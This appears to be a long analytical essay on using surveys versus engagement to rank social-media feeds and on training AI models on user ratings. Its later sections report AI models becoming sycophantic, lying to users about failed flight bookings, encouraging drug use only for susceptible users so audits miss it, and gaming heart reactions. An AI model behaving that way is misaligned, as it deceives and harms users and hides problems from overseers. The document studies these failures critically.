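Many companies use a simpler test of a survey question: whether the answers predict retention. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study at Meta, describes a question designed for this purpose. Right after recommending a video, the platform asked users how likely they were to come back for more posts like it. It asked other users one of two more familiar questions, about whether the video was worth their time or matched their interests. Each question received about 59,000 to 76,000 answers across 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025.

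The researchers ran several of the tests described above. They interviewed eight people about what the question meant to them. They checked that it correlated with the other two questions (0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with interests) without duplicating them. Then they trained a model to predict whether a user would return the next day, using 28 days of the user's activity and other information, and added the answers to each question in turn.

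| Survey answer added | Accuracy, all users | Ranking score, all users | Ranking score, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| Likely to return | 83.0% | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| Matches interests | 78.2% | 0.838 | 0.635 |

The ranking score is the chance that the model scores a random user who returned above a random user who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Only the question about returning improved the predictions significantly. Bakhshi and colleagues treat this as evidence that the question is valid, which it is if the question is meant to measure the intention to return. The result doesn't show that "worth your time" is a worse measure of value.

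Suppose 60 out of 100 users enjoy their evenings on an app, 40 wish they could stop, and 90% of each group comes back the next day. A survey question that perfectly separates the two groups won't help predict who returns, because both return at the same rate. A question about tomorrow's plans may predict who returns very well without separating the groups. A company that keeps only the questions that predict retention will therefore drop the first question, even though it distinguishes users who enjoy the app from those who wish they could stop, which retention doesn't.

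People can forecast their own behaviour without approving of it. Participants in the time-limit experiment predicted their future use quite accurately, yet most of those offered the tool chose to limit their use. Similarly, economists would have had no measure of passive-use value if they had kept only the surveys that agreed with travel-cost estimates.

The large gain from a single answer may come from people rating the platform rather than the video. Someone who loves the platform may say they are likely to return whatever the video was. Such answers would help predict which users return, but not which videos to show them. Asking the same person about a good video and a bad one would show whether their answer depends on the video.

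Meta's live test gives some evidence that the answers do contain information about videos. The researchers trained a second model to predict the answers, then moved videos up the feed if it gave them more than a 76% chance of a positive answer and down if it gave them less than 38%. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, or three in 10,000, with a margin of error almost as large as the gain. Complaints changed more: reported content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%. (The paper labels these changes both as percentages and as percentage points, but only a percentage makes sense for a count of sessions.)

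Retention doesn't define the benefit of fewer complaints, so the test isn't completely circular. However, the second model also used negative feedback signals to make its predictions, so part of the fall in complaints may come from those signals and not from the survey. The test also compared the new ranking only with the existing one, so it can't show whether the new question improves a feed more than "worth your time" does. Bakhshi and colleagues say their results cover only short-term return and don't establish longer-run value to users.

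A company can avoid this circularity by choosing a criterion other than its own growth before it sees the results. It could check which question best predicts the limits people set for themselves, or what they say about the app after a month away from it. If a question predicts these well but predicts retention badly, retention may be a poor measure of what users value.

### People who don't answer

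All these tests use the answers that people give, and most users ignore a pop-up survey. The NOAA panel treated a high rate of non-response as a serious fault in itself, but the damage depends on who is missing:

error in the average = share who don't answer × (average of those who answer − average of those who don't)

If 90% of people don't answer a survey but would have given the same answers as those who did, nonresponse causes no error. If only 20% don't answer but their approval would have been 50 points lower, the survey overstates approval by 10 points. This is why Johnston and colleagues call the response rate a poor guide to bias. They add that trying to raise the response rate can make the bias worse, which would happen if the extra effort mainly brought in more of the people who were already likely to answer.

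Konstantina Christakopoulou and colleagues at Google found in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (2020) that satisfied users were more likely to respond to a survey. They trained a model to predict both how satisfied a user would be and how likely that user was to respond, then weighted each response in inverse proportion to that likelihood. The correction reduced errors for groups that seldom responded, and satisfaction was higher in live tests of the new ranking.

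The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a service has 1,000 keen users, of whom 10% answer, and 1,000 casual users, of whom 2% answer.

| | Answers | Positive answers | Weight of each answer | Weighted positive answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen users | 100 | 80 | 10 | 800 |
| Casual users | 20 | 6 | 50 | 300 |
| Total | 120 | 86 | | 1,100 out of 2,000 |

The uncorrected figure is 72% positive, and the weighted figure is 55%. But weighting assumes that the casual users who answered are like those who didn't. Suppose only 200 of the 1,000 casual users are satisfied, and 3% of them answer, compared with 1.75% of the rest. The company still gets six positive answers out of 20. If the keen users' answers are representative, true satisfaction is then 50%, and weighting by whether someone is a casual user cannot correct the estimate.

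The Meta researchers weighted survey responses by age, region, time on the platform and activity, so that the weighted sample closely matched the intended population on all four. They also asked about videos that users had skipped, so the responses didn't come only from people who had chosen to watch. Platforms have an advantage over economists because they can see what non-respondents do in the app. But the survey is needed because behaviour doesn't fully reveal satisfaction, so some non-response bias is likely to remain.

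Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on assistants have a similar problem, since users choose when to press them and delighted or furious users have more reason to do so. Paid workers have to judge every pair they receive, which mostly removes non-response, but they may differ from the assistant's users.

A platform can check a satisfaction survey for nonresponse bias by comparing people who answer at once with those who answer only after a reminder. If the late group is less satisfied, people who never answer may well be even less satisfied. The platform could send the reminder to a random half of the users who ignored the first request to see how much the average changes as more reluctant people respond.

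## Feeds ranked by stated preferences, engagement or both

A validated survey question can still make little difference when a company uses the answers to rank a feed. Some researchers have therefore compared the feeds themselves, and the most direct comparison comes from Twitter.

### Three timelines for 806 people

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's ranking algorithm with 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said how each tweet's author seemed to feel, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they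 wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

The chronological timeline is a useful comparison because users choose whom to follow. If the ranked timeline is angrier, users' taste for angry accounts can't be the only reason.

The table shows how the ranked timeline differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| What participants reported | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
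| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the answers followed a bell curve, a political tweet from the ranked timeline would be angrier than one from the chronological timeline in about 70 of 100 random pairings, and less welcome to readers in about 55. The ranked tweets also expressed more hostility towards the author's political opponents (by 0.24 standard deviations) and left readers with a worse opinion of the other side (by 0.17 standard deviations).

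The last row of the table is the most important for choosing a training target. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the ranked timeline, and the audit's participants liked its tweets slightly better overall but liked its political tweets less. The audit is therefore much stronger evidence against using engagement to rank political tweets than against engagement ranking in general.

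Readers reported more of all four emotions in the survey when they saw the ranked timeline: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. The researchers had expected it to leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for retention and pleasant feelings should bring people back.

### The price of giving people what they ask for

Milli and colleagues used the same answers to build a third timeline. They scored each of a person's roughly 20 tweets 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, then kept the ten highest, breaking ties at random. This stated-preference timeline contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement timeline, and more happiness.

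Nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. A Democrat's timeline, for example, would lose Republican tweets insulting Democrats but keep Democratic tweets insulting Republicans. The drop in partisanship came mostly from showing fewer tweets by the other side overall. The engagement and stated-preference timelines did not differ significantly in how their tweets affected readers' opinions of either side.

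This is a drawback for anyone who hopes surveys will make feeds less divisive, although it may not be a large one. The survey allowed only three answers for about 20 tweets, so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostile content fell sharply without the extra exposure to the reader's own side. People seem to have been willing to see civil tweets from opponents, but random tie-breaking didn't favour those tweets.

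Amanda Agan and colleagues had found the opposite pattern on Facebook, where ranking by engagement increased exposure to people's own racial or religious group and ranking by stated preferences reduced it. One possible explanation is that people favour their own race or religion mostly by reflex, but favour their own political side both by reflex and on purpose. In that case, asking them to reflect would reduce only the racial or religious favouritism.

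The stated-preference timeline was an exploratory simulation that nobody used. About half of the tweets it could draw on had been picked by the engagement algorithm. It also used people's actual answers about each tweet, which a platform would have to predict, so a real system would probably match people's wishes less closely. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The data predate Twitter's renaming to X in July 2023 and later versions of its ranking, so the effect sizes describe an older product.

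### Likes agree with people's values and replies may not

More recent data from X suggest the same thing. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024 for *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (2026). Participants rated the importance of 19 basic values from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as caring, achievement and tradition. The researchers then used a language model to classify each post in the participants' feeds by the values it expressed.

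The researchers correlated each person's ranking of the values with other rankings of the same values, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with a correlation of 0.30. But the values that X's algorithm was more likely to promote had a correlation of −0.15 with people's own rankings. This correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though the Republican figure was slightly positive in a replication.

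The values in posts that people liked or reposted correlated positively with the values they stated, at between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the action and the party. The correlation for replies was close to zero, and slightly negative for Democrats. People often reply to argue, and in code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which Democrats argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm then shows them more such posts.

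The evidence for this loop is thin. The data on personal engagement contain 961 actions by 149 people, and only 6.8% of those actions, about 65, were replies. The researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test. If the mechanism is real, X could bring its feed closer to users' stated values by giving replies less weight, without asking users any questions.

A questionnaire about life in general is also an imperfect guide to what people want from a feed. Someone who ranks caring as their most important value may open X to check football scores.

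### Feeds that people could actually use

Researchers outside the social media companies can now re-rank real feeds with a browser extension. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) re-ranked feeds by Schwartz's list of values in two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants. In one, the researchers took each value's weight from a questionnaire, and in the other, participants set the weights themselves and watched their feed change. Participants then saw the new feed and X's usual one side by side, unlabeled, and tried to identify which was which.

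Participants could tell the feeds apart, though less easily when they had adjusted several values at once. Across 188 re-ranked feeds, the new order had an average correlation of 0.06 with the old one, which means that two posts kept their relative order only about 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Ranking by people's stated values therefore produced a very different feed. The experiments tested whether people recognised that feed, not whether they would rather use it.

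The largest field experiment ranked posts by what people other than the users considered a good feed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of desktop users for up to six months around the 2024 US election. It assigned 9,386 people to the normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. One alternative moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and insults and outrage down, and another inserted news from 95 credible sources. Automated classifiers scored the posts, and the ranking did not use users' survey answers.

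| Outcome, all five alternatives combined | Change compared with normal ranking |
|---|---|
| Hostility between parties (index) | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Users' reported experience (index) | −0.038 standard deviations |

The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That is small, but Stray and colleagues estimate that it reverses about two and a half years of the gap's long-run growth in the United States. The rise in time on X suggests that its ranking wasn't maximizing time spent, so a platform may be able to make some changes without losing engagement.

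Users reported slightly worse experiences, even though the changes were meant to benefit them or society. The added news and a set of posts that challenged political stereotypes caused most of the decline. The version that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations with no significant loss in user experience. A feed that experts consider healthy is therefore a third target, separate from what people click and what they say they want. This makes the experiment only indirect evidence about ranking by stated preferences.

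The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so changing those feeds too might have larger effects. But many participants dropped out, and the final survey got only 3,739 responses.

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues had earlier demoted hostile partisan posts on X for ten days and found a similar reduction of 2.1 points on the same scale. According to Milli and colleagues, people in that experiment liked and shared posts as much as before. Participants in the Twitter audit had often said they didn't want such posts. Removing what people say they dislike may therefore reduce engagement less than trying to find what they say they love.

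### Ratings against actions on a film site

Unlike these experiments, *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?* (Zhao, Harper and colleagues, 2018) compared a live service trained on stated preferences with the same service trained on behaviour, giving each version to different people. In 2017, the team assigned 1,508 volunteers on MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by university researchers, to one of six recommenders for at least a month.

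One recommender predicted the star rating a user would give each film. Another used the same type of model to predict whether the user would take a positive action, such as clicking for details, adding the film to a wish list or rating it at least four stars. The comparison doesn't fully separate stated preferences from engagement, because a high rating also counted as a positive action.

Users with the action-based recommender visited the front page more, browsed more pages of suggestions and took more positive actions on the front page. They also gave more low ratings and clicked "not interested" more often. Zhao and colleagues think this helps explain why companies moved from ratings to behaviour. Netflix, for example, once offered a prize for better rating predictions, but its engineers later argued that ranking by predicted ratings would leave out films people want to watch even though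 they wouldn't rate them highly.

The two groups reported similar overall satisfaction despite their difference in activity. Across the whole site, people who browsed more suggestions tended to be less satisfied, perhaps because they hadn't found anything to watch. With about 60 answers per recommender, though, the study could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so it can't rule out that one recommender left people moderately happier.

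A third recommender combined the predicted rating and the predicted action, learning from users' responses how much weight to give each. It kept the increase in front-page visits and positive actions without a significant increase in browsing. This mildly supports using both kinds of data, but the lack of a significant increase doesn't prove that people browsed less than with the action-based version, and negative actions still rose.

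The researchers also trained a recommender to maximise the chance that a user would return within a week. It didn't significantly increase returns, and people tended to find its suggestions less accurate and less attractive. The design was simple, and companies with far more data may do better, but the result fits the earlier point that return visits are hard to train on.

### From a few answers to a score for every video

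MovieLens is unusual because rating films is the main thing people do there. On a video app, hardly anyone answers surveys. *SAQRec*, by Zhang, Shi and colleagues, analysed data from Kuaishou in which questionnaires accounted for about 1% of the interactions. A platform therefore has to estimate what people would have said about everything else, usually in four steps.

The platform first shows a question to a random sample of viewers, then weights the answers to correct for non-response, as described earlier. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, report doing this at TikTok, and Zhang and colleagues cap the weights at Kuaishou. Without a cap, a response from someone with a one in 1,000 chance of answering would count as 1,000 responses, so a single careless tap could distort the result.

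The platform then trains a model to predict the answer from data about the user and the video, and adds the prediction to the ranking score, as in the earlier example of the quarrel and the repair guide. TikTok's formula has the same form, with a separate weight for each possible survey answer. Cunningham and colleagues report that five of the seven platforms in the industry workshop said they already used survey predictions. YouTube has described using a neural network to predict survey responses for everyone, including the great majority who never answer.

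Zhang and colleagues go further by using the predictions to retrain the recommender. They compare their satisfaction model to the reward model in RLHF. It also helps to separate a user's past clicks into satisfying and disappointing ones. In a seven-day test on Kuaishou, watch time and the ratio of positive to negative feedback both rose.

In January 2026 Meta described a system for Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. The company asks a random sample of viewers how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5, and converts each answer to a yes or no. A new model predicts each video's chance of a yes. Videos with a high chance get a modest boost, and those with a low chance move down.

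Meta compared the model with its older rule for guessing interests. Accuracy, the share of all guesses that were right, rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. Precision, the share of predicted matches that were real, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall, the share of real matches that the system found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. These figures together imply that about 39% of the videos were real matches, which makes it possible to work out what happens to 100 typical videos:

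| | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Videos predicted to match | 37 | 41 |
| Of these, real matches | 18 | 26 |
| Real matches missed | 21 | 13 |

The improvement is substantial, but the old rule was very easy to beat. Always guessing "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rule. Even the new model is wrong about 15 of the 41 videos it picks out.

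In a live test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of content rules fell by 0.34%. The survey results are good evidence that the predictions work, since they come from new answers about new videos. The engagement figure is harder to interpret without a definition of "total". It is far larger than the gains in the other Meta study of survey-based ranking, by Bakhshi and colleagues, where the rate of likes rose by only 0.17%.

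Other tests also show benefits. After TikTok launched its survey model, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. At Facebook in 2020, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts reduced views of misinformation by 12% over 15 days, according to documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

All these results come from companies testing their own products, and companies have little reason to publish failures. In each case, the company added the survey score to a ranking that already used engagement. The tests therefore support adding survey answers to engagement data, but they don't show how a feed ranked mainly by survey answers would perform.

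### What the survey adds when engagement predicts the answer

Meta's survey model takes the main ranking model's predictions of likes, watch time and other actions as its inputs. This is practical because a few thousand survey answers a day are enough to train a small layer on top of an existing model, but far too few to train a large model covering billions of videos. But a survey model built on engagement predictions may add little information beyond them.

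The earlier example shows how this can happen. The political quarrel had a 0.05 chance of a comment and a 0.30 chance of a "worth my time" answer. The repair guide had chances of 0.01 and 0.60. Suppose the platform's survey model had learned to predict those answers from comments alone:

predicted "worth my time" = 0.675 − 7.5 × chance of a comment

The ranking score gave a click a weight of 1, a comment 10 and the survey 2. Putting the prediction into that score gives:

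score = click + 10 × comment + 2 × (0.675 − 7.5 × comment) = click − 5 × comment + 1.35

The scores are still 1.30 for the quarrel and 1.45 for the guide, but the survey term is gone. Its only effect was to change the weight of a comment from +10 to −5. The platform could have produced the same ranking without a survey score if it had known to use that weight.

That is still useful, because nobody would have guessed the weight without asking users. The platform learns from the survey how to interpret behaviour, but in this example it still can't tell apart two posts that draw the same behaviour. A lively discussion of flood defences with the same chances of a click and a comment as the quarrel would get the same score, even if every reader found it valuable.

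Real survey models combine many signals in ways that a single set of weights can't reproduce, and they usually add information about the user and the video. But any model's prediction for a particular video can draw only on its inputs, so it misses any part of a person's opinion that isn't reflected in them. The exception is the rare case where the platform asks that person about that video.

Bakhshi and colleagues measured how well each kind of engagement predicts the answer to their survey question about returning, and found very little overlap for any single signal. They present this as evidence that the survey captures something new, but their ranking model then estimates the answers partly from predicted engagement. If behaviour is only weakly related to the answer, a model that relies on behaviour will recover little of it. Several weak signals may be informative in combination, but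 the model is still far from precise. The researchers set the threshold for demoting a video so that about 60% of demotions would be correct.

Yu and colleagues found that language, region and device were the three most important of the features they tested for one part of TikTok's model. These user features may help predict who complains, but they are the same for every video a person sees, so they can't change the order of that person's feed unless the model combines them with facts about the video.

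One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers. Even a perfect model can have a correlation that low, because each answer is partly luck. Suppose half of all videos have a 50% chance of a yes and the other half have a 70% chance. A model that predicted every chance exactly would still have a correlation of only about 0.2 with the individual answers. The correlation therefore doesn't show how good a model is unless we also know how much the chance of a yes varies between videos.

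A better check would use new survey answers from randomly selected users to compare the survey model with the best reweighting of the platform's existing engagement predictions. If the survey model does no better, its extra features add nothing. Meta's comparison with its old rule doesn't show whether those features help, because that rule was so weak.

### One set of preferences, two kinds of data

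Joint estimation, a method economists use, combines what people do with what they say more systematically. In 1992 Trudy Cameron published a model that used Texas anglers' fishing trips together with their answers to a contingent valuation question. She treated both as evidence of the same preferences, so she could test whether the two kinds of data agreed.

Two years later, Wiktor Adamowicz, Jordan Louviere and Michael Williams applied the idea to choices between recreation sites. They had records of the sites people visited and the same kind of data from a survey, in which people chose between invented sites. A simplified version of their model has one equation for each:

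value of a site in a real choice = b × features + noise₁

value of a site in a survey choice = b × features + noise₂

The features might be travel cost, water quality and wildlife, and *b* is the weight a person gives each one. The noise covers everything the researcher can't see, such as a friend's suggestion or a lapse of attention. People choose the site with the highest total.

The weights *b* are the same in both equations, but the noise may be larger in one of them. That matters because choices reveal only how large the weights are compared with the noise. If people answer a survey carelessly, every estimated weight shrinks towards zero, even if their preferences haven't changed. The scale parameter corrects for this:

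scale = spread of noise₁ / spread of noise₂

weights estimated from the survey = scale × weights estimated from real choices

Suppose the survey answers are twice as noisy as the real choices, so that the scale is 0.5. All the numbers below are invented.

| Feature of a lake | Weight from real visits | Weight from the survey, same preferences | Weight from the survey, different preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
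| Each dollar of travel cost | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Clean water | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Rare birds | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The two columns reflect identical preferences and differ only in noise. In both, dividing the weight on clean water by the weight on a dollar gives a value of $15, and rare birds are worth $5. Between two lakes that differ only in cleanliness, the first column predicts that 77% of people choose the clean one, while the second, from the survey, predicts 65% because its responses are noisier.

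In the last column, clean water is still worth $15, but birds are worth $20. Multiplying the first column by a single number can't produce these values. People may have exaggerated their interest in birds, or they may care about birds in a way that doesn't affect where they swim.

To test for such differences, the researcher fits the data twice, once with separate weights for visits and survey answers and once with shared weights and a scale. The separate version always fits at least as well, so the question is whether it fits much better:

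test statistic = 2 × (log-likelihood with separate weights − log-likelihood with shared weights)

The log-likelihood measures how well a model fits, and higher is better. The test statistic is twice the difference between the two versions' log-likelihoods. The separate version has six numbers to estimate, two more than the shared version, so chance alone would push the statistic above 5.99 only 5% of the time. If the log-likelihood is −1,200 for the separate version and −1,201.5 for the shared one, the statistic is 3 and the data are consistent with shared preferences. If the shared version's is −1,210 instead, the statistic is 20 and they aren't.

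When Adamowicz and colleagues analysed their two data sets separately, people's preferences seemed to differ between them. Once the researchers allowed for a difference in scale, the preferences were similar, and combining the data improved the estimates.

### What a platform could borrow

None of the platform studies described here uses this test, so applying it to feeds is an inference. A platform could describe each post by a few features, such as how well it fits the user's interests, whether a friend posted it and how angry its tone is. It could then estimate how much each feature matters for clicks and for survey answers.

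Noisy survey answers can make a feature's weight small, and without a scale parameter, the platform might conclude that people hardly care about that feature. Comparing the features' weights with one another avoids this mistake.

The test would also show where clicks and survey answers disagree. The Twitter audit suggests that fit with a user's interests might pass and anger in political posts would fail, since the ranking selected angrier political tweets and people wanted them less. The platform could rely on its plentiful clicks for features that pass, and save its scarce survey answers to estimate the features that fail separately. At present, companies tend to use one survey score with one weight for everything, although some told the workshop that the same model worked better on some subjects than others, with cats and politics as examples.

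Adamowicz and colleagues could also design their survey so that features varied independently. On real rivers and lakes, the cleanest water may also be the furthest away, which makes it hard to tell whether people who don't go there are avoiding the distance or don't care about clean water. Feeds have the same problem if most of the political posts near the top are angry. A platform could ask people to choose between a calm post and an angry one on the same subject, even if its ranking would rarely show them the calm one.

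The method would need some changes to work on a feed. The model for clicks would have to include each post's position on the screen. An item-level survey covers only one post, so it doesn't offer a choice between posts. And with millions of clicks and answers, even a trivial difference in preferences would cause the test to fail, so the platform should consider the size of the difference as well as its statistical significance.

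## Assistants trained on approval or on use

Training an assistant on ratings changes the thing being rated, whereas an economist's one-time survey about a lake leaves the lake the same. Developers adjust the assistant so that its replies score higher, rate the new replies, and adjust it again. After enough rounds, most of its replies are unlike any that the original raters saw. The assistant also talks to the people who rate it, so it can raise its score by changing what they believe.

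### How a small error grows

Suppose an assistant gives two kinds of advice. Candid advice is worth 10 to the user and flattering advice is worth 8, but users approve of 48% of the candid replies and 52% of the flattering ones. At first, 10% of replies are flattering. In each round of training, each kind of reply becomes more or less common in proportion to how often users approve of it:

new odds of a flattering reply = old odds × (52 / 48)

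| Rounds of training | Flattering replies | Approval | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 48.4% | 9.8 |
| 20 | 36% | 49.4% | 9.3 |
| 50 | 86% | 51.4% | 8.3 |
| 100 | 99.7% | 52.0% | 8.0 |

A survey at the start would show 48.4% approval, compared with 48% if every reply were candid, a difference too small to worry anyone. After 100 rounds almost every reply is flattering, but a developer who tracks only approval has seen it rise steadily, which looks like progress.

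The numbers are invented and real training is messier, but any method that favours high-scoring replies has this tendency. As with the comedies and documentaries, the harm comes from an error that favours one kind of item over another, and here training also makes that kind more common. A correction factor, which might fix a survey, won't fix this, because it is estimated from the old replies and the assistant now writes different ones.

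The harm from the error depends on how long training continues. If training had stopped after 20 rounds, the user would have lost only half a point. The penalty that developers use to keep an assistant close to its starting model has an effect similar to stopping early.

### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model much more sycophantic. A sycophantic assistant tends to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

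The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, although each had looked beneficial by itself. For example, if the main signal scores a candid reply 3 points above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering reply 2 points higher, the candid reply still leads by 1 point when either new signal is added but trails by 1 when both are.

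OpenAI didn't publish a test that separates the effects of the changes. It says user feedback can favour more agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift. The episode is therefore good evidence that thumbs data carries this risk, but not that it alone caused the problem.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new version looked good, but none of its pre-launch checks tracked sycophancy. A small group of users tried the version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. It had measured that response by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so apparently neither what users said nor what they did showed a problem.

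OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday after the launch and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good.

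### Replies that take the user's side

Experiments suggest why the users who tried the update might have liked it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed users' actions, and found that the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

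They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real dispute of their own with an AI model over eight rounds of chat.

| Effect of a supportive reply, compared with a critical one | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own dispute |
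|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who received criticism.

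Training on these quality ratings would teach an assistant to take people's side. Asking raters which reply is more accurate, as suggested earlier, might not help, because many of Cheng and colleagues' participants described the supportive model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They had only their own account of the dispute, and the supportive replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

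The experiments had no neutral condition, so the differences combine the effect of hearing "you were right" with the effect of hearing "you were wrong". The researchers had considered neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. Nobody had judged who was at fault in the participants' own disputes, so some of the people who felt more certain may have been right. The claim that sycophancy drives engagement rests on people's stated intentions to use the model again, not on actual return visits.

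*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) uses a neutral comparison, an AI that presents several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. It also examines what happens to people's view of human company over time. If an assistant makes friendships seem like hard work, people may return to it more often partly for that reason.

### From simulated users to real ones

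Several months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when developers repeatedly train a model on users' ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In each round, a small model, Llama 3 8B, talked to users played by language models, and the researchers trained it towards the highest-rated conversations and away from the lowest-rated ones.

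The model started out well behaved but learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training. When its flight-booking tool failed, it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings when told about it. It also learned to encourage users to take drugs when they wanted that encouragement.

In a further test, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else sensible advice, which maximizes its average rating. This makes the harm hard to find. Even if the model misled all of these users, someone reading 20 random conversations would have a two in three chance of seeing nothing wrong. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change.

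The researchers tried mixing safety data into the training, which did little to reduce the harm even when it made up three-quarters of the data, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of travelling instead.

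These results show what training on ratings can do, but they don't measure how often it happens. The researchers chose situations where they expected problems, and real people may be harder to please with bad advice than simulated users. The GPT-4o update later caused a milder version of the problem in a product with real users.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly on heart reactions, which users can add to a reply. They built a model to predict which replies would get a heart and combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

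| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot therefore learned to say goodbye, and in some conversations the version trained with the highest weight on hearts did so at every turn, even though the user kept replying.

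Hearts are rare, at about one per 1,000 replies, so a 28% increase means only 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies, while the number of replies containing "bye" rose by about 2,080. Some of those goodbyes may have been appropriate, but the small gain in hearts does not justify the increase.

The measure had passed sensible tests before training. New users who gave a larger share of hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. The model's predictions also correlated at 0.95 with the actual changes in heart reactions across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But none of those versions had been trained directly to earn hearts. A validity test on existing replies can't show how a measure will perform once training produces replies that exploit its errors.

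Han and colleagues found the lower weight a reasonable compromise. They also suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. This would prevent predicted hearts from making up for an unhelpful reply, which can happen when a developer adds the scores together.

Another problem with user ratings is that the person who rates a reply usually also wrote the question. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask about more specialised topics than other people and also prefer more technical answers. A reward model may then learn that specialised questions should get answers full of jargon, so a patient who asks about a rare disease would get an answer suited to a doctor. Developers can reduce this error by assigning questions to raters at random or by accounting for who is rating, but collecting ratings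 through a thumbs-up button involves neither.

### Keeping the conversation going

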